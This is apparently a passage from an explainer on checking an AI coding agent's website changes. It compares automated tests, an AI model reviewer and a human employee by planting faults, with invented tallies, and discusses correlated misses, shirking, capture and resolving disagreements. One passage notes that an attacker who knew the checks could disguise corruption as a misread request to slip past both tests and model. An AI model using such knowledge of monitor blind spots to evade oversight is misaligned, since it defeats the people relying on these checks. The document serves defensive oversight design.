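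Popov and colleagues prove that requiring different methods is a robust choice in the worst case, even when nobody knows how reliable each method will be. That is a reason to start with checks that use different methods, but the shop still has to measure how they perform together.

Designers can test whether checks fail together by planting known faults. Bishop describes an experiment in which researchers switched on individual faults in reactor-shutdown programs and counted how often pairs of faults caused failures together. They divided each count by the number expected if the faults caused failures independently. Some ratios were far above 1 and others far below it. In one kind of pair with a low ratio, one program's fault could only turn a 0 into a 1 and the other's could only turn a 1 into a 0, so the two programs never gave the same wrong answer.

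Suppose the shop's engineers plant 100 faults, one at a time, in copies of earlier changes. The tests miss 30 and the AI model misses 20. If they failed independently, 6 faults would get past both (30% × 20% × 100). Instead, 15 do, which is 2.5 times as many. The model catches 80% of all the faults but only half of those the tests missed.

The shop also has a customer-service employee check the new page by using it and comparing it with orders she remembers. She misses 30 faults, more than the model does, but the tests catch all but 7 of those. Pairing her with the tests therefore leaves fewer faults undetected than pairing the model with them. Sorting these invented results by kind of fault shows why.

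| Kind of fault | Planted | Tests miss | Model misses | Tests and model both miss | Employee misses | Tests and employee both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding slip | 40 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 17 | 2 |
| Misread request | 30 | 16 | 12 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong access rule | 30 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 30 | 7 |

The tests and the model both rely on the written request, and 11 of the 15 errors that both miss are misreadings of it. The employee knows what customers mean by a past order without relying on the request. She overlooks many coding slips, but the tests catch nearly all of those.

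The shop could use her in place of the model, or keep both. With all three checks, between 0 and 5 of the faults would get through, including at most one coding slip, one misread request and three wrong access rules. The counts for each pair of checks aren't enough to determine the exact number, so the engineers have to go through the list of faults and count those missed by all three. They could also improve the request, for example by having the employee write ten sample results before the agent starts, and then repeat the experiment.

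The comparison between the model and the employee uses only the 30 faults that the tests missed. The model missed 15 of these and the employee missed 7. With so few faults, the model's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 33% to 67%, and hers from about 12% to 41%. The shop should plant more faults before it makes an expensive decision. It should also include changes without faults, so that it can count false alarms.

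The same method can detect shirking. The shop can tell the employee on some days that she is the last check, and on others that two checks have already passed the change. If she misses 7 of those 30 faults in the first case and 14 in the second, knowing about the earlier checks has cut her catches from 23 to 16, or about 30%. Bunn recommends that outsiders design such exercises, because guards are unlikely to take the idea that they shirk seriously. He also warns that people behave differently when they know they are being tested, so the planted faults should be mixed in with ordinary work.

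### What planted faults cannot show

People can plant only the faults they think of. If the same engineers write the tests and choose the faults, the results will make the tests look better than they are. It helps to use faults from real incidents and faults invented by someone who has not seen the tests, but neither covers a kind of failure that nobody has encountered.

The mix of planted faults also affects the result. In the test, 15% of the planted faults got past both the tests and the model. If 80% of the agent's real faults are coding slips and the other two kinds are equally common, both checks will miss about 7%. If half are misread requests and the rest are split evenly between the other two kinds, both will miss about 21%. The shop should therefore look at each kind of fault separately and keep a record of the faults the agent actually makes.

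No such experiment can measure the rate of rare joint failures. Even if two checks never missed the same fault in 100 attempts, their true rate of joint failure could still be as high as 3%. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives a more extreme example. Suppose each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could run them for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure. They might conclude that the versions were independent and expect a joint failure only about once in ten billion hours, when the true rate is a thousand times higher.

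Engineers can therefore use testing to find that checks are not independent, but not to prove that they are independent enough for systems on which many lives depend. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a lower reliability target or give up proving by experiment that they have met the original one. For a page of past orders, a joint failure rate of a few percent may be tolerable, because the shop can undo the change.

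Planted faults also don't show how well the checks would catch deliberate corruption. An attacker who knew the checks would disguise the damage as a misread request, since the tests and the model both miss more than a third of those. The shop can hire people to attack the system and judge it by the worst result instead of the average.

Planted faults also reveal little about capture. A reviewer may report every planted fault, because doing so upsets nobody, and still keep quiet about a real fault that would delay an important launch. Unannounced checks of real releases are a better test of capture, if someone paid by a different party does them.

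### When the checks disagree

Disagreement between checks is often a sign that they are working. The tests and the AI model differ on 20 of the 100 planted faults, while the tests and the employee differ on 46. A manager who treated disagreement as a sign of poor quality would choose the model over the employee and let through twice as many faults.

The simplest rule is that any objection stops the change until somebody has looked into it. Under this rule, 7 planted faults get past the tests and the employee, compared with 53 if both had to object to stop a change.

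Bishop similarly compares two programs that stop the system whenever they disagree with three that take a majority vote. If each program has a 50% chance of being free of faults and, pessimistically, all faulty programs give the same wrong answers, the pair has a 75% chance of being safe and the vote only 50%. The pair will stop the system more often, but a change to a website can usually wait a day.

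Before comparing verdicts, it helps to ask whether the checks really disagree. Suppose the security reviewer objects that one customer can see another's orders, but all the tests pass. If none of the tests involved two customers, they can't show whether she is right, so even a hundred passes should not count against her objection.

The reviewer should then give evidence that others can reproduce, such as the steps that made the wrong address appear. If the steps reproduce the fault, the agent fixes it, and the engineers add a new test and run all the checks again, because a repair can introduce other faults. If nobody can reproduce the problem, someone who has not yet taken part should examine it. The checkers should record their verdicts before discussing them, because otherwise the most confident checker may persuade the rest.

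The change's author and the development manager should not settle any remaining disputes, since both want the change to pass. The release owner can overrule the tests or the AI model if she gives a written reason. If she wants to overrule the security reviewer, the decision should go to someone who isn't evaluated on meeting launch dates. The shop should later count how many of the overruled objections turned out to be right.

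Changes that every check approves need review too, because all 15 faults that the tests and the model both missed would have looked like agreement. The shop can pick a few approved changes at random each month and have an outsider examine them thoroughly. Any fault the outsider finds got past every check, so the engineers should work out what the checks had in common and plant similar faults in the next round.
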